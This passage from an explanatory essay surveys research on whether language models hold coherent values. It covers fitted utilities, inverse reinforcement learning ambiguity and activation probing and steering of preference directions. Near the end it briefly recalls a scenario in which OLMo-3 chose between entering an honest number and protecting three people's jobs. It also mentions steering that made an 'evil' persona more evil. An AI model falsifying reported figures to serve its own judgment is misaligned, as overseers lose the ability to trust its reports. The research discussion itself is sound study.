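Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the prompts affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across all these changes.

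Larger changes had larger effects. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. It instead uses 100 "ladders" of statements that increase by degrees, and compares every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a ladder offered increasing sums of money, for example, a model that likes money should choose the money more often at each step. Based on the results, the paper questions whether models have coherent values at all.

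The values inferred from a model's choices can also depend on the length of its answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested ten models from five families on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. For short answers, the models picked one of two actions, and Nair and Wang used the picks to infer the importance of 301 values, such as honesty and privacy. For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most, and each value was scored by how early it appeared. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, though fine-tuning the models as assistants modestly improved the agreement. The study only covered models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a model might put an argument first because it is easy to explain. Still, a probe trained on one kind of answer would probably predict the other kind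 poorly.

The most informative critique concerns whether the preferences motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven recent models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, so the preferences were coherent. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the work won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models judged the work without seeing the prompts. The table gives the results of this and three other comparisons, with ties excluded.

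| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version's work judged better (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds one it ranks low | 51.2 |
| Urges the model to do its best | Contains no such appeal | 76.8 |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2 |
| Winning funds something harmful | Mentions no sponsor | 40.5 |

A favourite outcome made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote, although they could clearly write better when urged to, and worse when the cause was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a preference works as an incentive. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the preferences do nothing. A conscientious translator may do equally good work whether the profits go to a hospital or a casino, and still care which gets them. Zhou and Ackerman also cite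 a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

### Why even perfect behaviour leaves the reward open

Even if we could watch everything a model does, in every setting, we could not tell from its behaviour alone what it is trying to achieve. Researchers call the quantity an agent maximises its reward, and they call working out the reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that more than one reward always fits the same behaviour. In the simplest case, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever we observe.

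Less trivial solutions exist too. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that we can add a certain kind of bonus to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. We give each state *s* a number, its potential *F*(*s*). Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the new reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + F(s') - F(s)$$

For example, a robot might carry medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a patient, either along a corridor or through the lobby. Its original reward is minus one for every minute a step takes. We give the lobby a potential of 10 and everywhere else 0.

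| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy to corridor | −1 | −1 |
| Corridor to patient | −1 | −1 |
| Pharmacy to lobby | −2 | 8 |
| Lobby to patient | −3 | −13 |

Under both rewards, the corridor route totals −2 and the lobby route totals −5, so the robot takes the corridor. But the new reward makes the robot seem to strongly like entering the lobby and strongly dislike leaving it. The difference would matter if the trip could end in the lobby, because stopping there would earn −2 under the original reward and 8 under the new one.

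Forced choices between complete outcomes avoid this ambiguity about how a total is divided among steps, but they have another problem that also affects observations of behaviour.

### The agent that perfectly minimises its reward

The robot example assumes that the agent chooses the best route. Real agents make mistakes, and we usually want to allow for them. A chess player who loses every game may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

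Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this observation into a theorem in 2018. They describe an agent by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which is a rule for turning any reward into behaviour. The behaviour we observe is *p*(*R*). Now define a second planner that does whatever the first would do with the opposite reward:

$$p^-(R) = p(-R), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^-(-R) = p(R)$$

An agent with the opposite reward and the second planner therefore behaves identically in every situation. If *p* perfectly maximises its reward, *p*⁻ perfectly minimises it. Suppose a model always picks the treatment that cures the patient. At least three accounts fit:

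| Reward for cure | Reward for death | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the most reward |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the least reward |
| 0 | 0 | Picks the cure whatever the rewards are |

More observations don't help, because all three accounts predict every choice. The planner in the last row predicts the same choices whatever the reward is, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward.

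Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest account doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs turns any program for *p* and *R* into a program for their opposites, so the two lengths differ by at most a small fixed amount. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that some absurd accounts, such as a fully rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does, come within a fixed amount of the shortest possible program. An account that includes a person's biases and mistakes may well be longer.

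They conclude that we need assumptions about how behaviour relates to values, and that we can't get these from behaviour itself. The usual assumption is that an agent mostly pursues what it values. This rules out the possibility that the agent values the opposite of what it pursues, just as a single undisputed label shows which of two opposite sets of truth labels is correct.

Driving values are by definition whatever determines which outcomes a model's behaviour promotes, so the assumption looks harmless for them. A model that minimises suffering is just as welcome if we describe it as maximising minus suffering. But the definition doesn't distinguish aims from failures. A weak chess program would wrongly count as valuing defeat, because its moves promote it.

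Mazeika and colleagues had to make such an assumption. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They treated this as an expression of indifference and averaged the results from the two orders to get 50%. Averaging improved predictions of new choices, which is good evidence for separating the effect of position from the effect of the outcome. But the same answers would also fit a model that prefers saying "A" and lets that preference decide close cases. We can't choose between these explanations without an assumption about how the model turns its values into answers.

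With a language model, we can also look at the computation that produces its behaviour. If we found that the model computes a number for each option and then picks the option with the largest, we could reject the explanation that it picks the cure from habit. We still couldn't distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser in any deeper sense, because we could describe the same computation by flipping the sign of every number and saying that the model picks the smallest.

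### Changing activations to see whether choices shift

A probe can predict a model's choices from a feature that doesn't affect them. We can test whether a feature affects choices by steering the model, adding a candidate direction to its activations while it runs and seeing whether its choices change.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fulfilling a harmful request, and let the models choose which to complete. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a probe with a correlation of 0.87 would order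 about 83% of random pairs correctly. A probe trained on another model's summary of each task's content did worse.

For the steering test, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. The change was at most 6% of a typical activation's length. Over 150 pairs, the share of answers choosing the favoured task rose from about 1% at one extreme to about 99% at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The method worked about as well when only one of the two tasks was harmful.

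When they steered only one of two harmless tasks, making it less attractive worked much better than making it more attractive. They suspect the model already rated most ordinary tasks highly. An earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had reported only a weak steering effect. The choice of layer may matter a lot, since steering worked best at layer 23 while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

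Other work confirms that the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows. Steering along one direction raised the study's measure of success from 13% to 53%, but the direction that best separated the cases reached only 16% and caused refusals and repetition. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, for truthfulness, directions fitted like a probe steered more weakly than the difference between the two classes' average activations, and had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with it. A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the concept.

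The success on Gemma is strong evidence that the direction, or something closely connected to it, influences choices between tasks, but it doesn't yet show that the direction represents value. Suppose a model picks whichever treatment it expects to cure more patients. If we push along a direction that represents how likely a treatment is to work, the model will choose that treatment more often, although only its belief has changed. Pushing along a direction that only meant "do this one" would also change the model's choices.

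Gilg and colleagues have other evidence against some of these possibilities. Gemma scored responses to harmful requests 4.5 points lower than responses to harmless ones when it was the ordinary assistant, but 1.2 points higher when it played an evil character. The scores wouldn't reverse like this if they reflected a fixed property of the text, such as how harmful it is. The probe that read only the content of the conversation scored the harmful responses lower in both cases. Telling the model that it adores cheese also raised the scores of tasks about cheese.

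The reversal also suggests that the direction represents what is good according to the character the model is playing. Steering along it shifted the choices of six characters from about 5% to about 95% on average, and in open-ended conversation it appeared to make the evil character more evil. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all the characters, which might belong to the model itself, and found no clear sign of them. Someone trying to make a model behave better by steering it towards "good" would first have to know which character it was playing.

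The preference direction, which was found with supervision, also separates true statements from false ones. In Gemma, their average scores differed by about 1.9 standard deviations, enough for a random true statement to outscore a random false one roughly nine times in ten. A similar overlap appeared on COPA, where the unsupervised search for truth found pleasantness. A plausible explanation is that an assistant's training rewards both true answers and pleasant, harmless ones, so the model represents these qualities partly together.

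Steering could also help determine the sign of a direction found without labels. We would steer the model along the direction and call "better" whichever end makes it choose an option more often. This replaces a human label with Armstrong and Mindermann's assumption that the model pursues what it values. Gilg and colleagues didn't need this step because training their probe on choices had already set the sign.

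The experiments test which task a model takes on, and a model might decide differently when weighing the consequences of its actions. In the hospital story, OLMo-3 chose between entering an honest number and protecting three people's jobs. A direction learned from task preferences would be a much better candidate for a value that drives the model's choices if pushing along it also changed which number the model entered, without changing what it believed about the bonus or the average wait.
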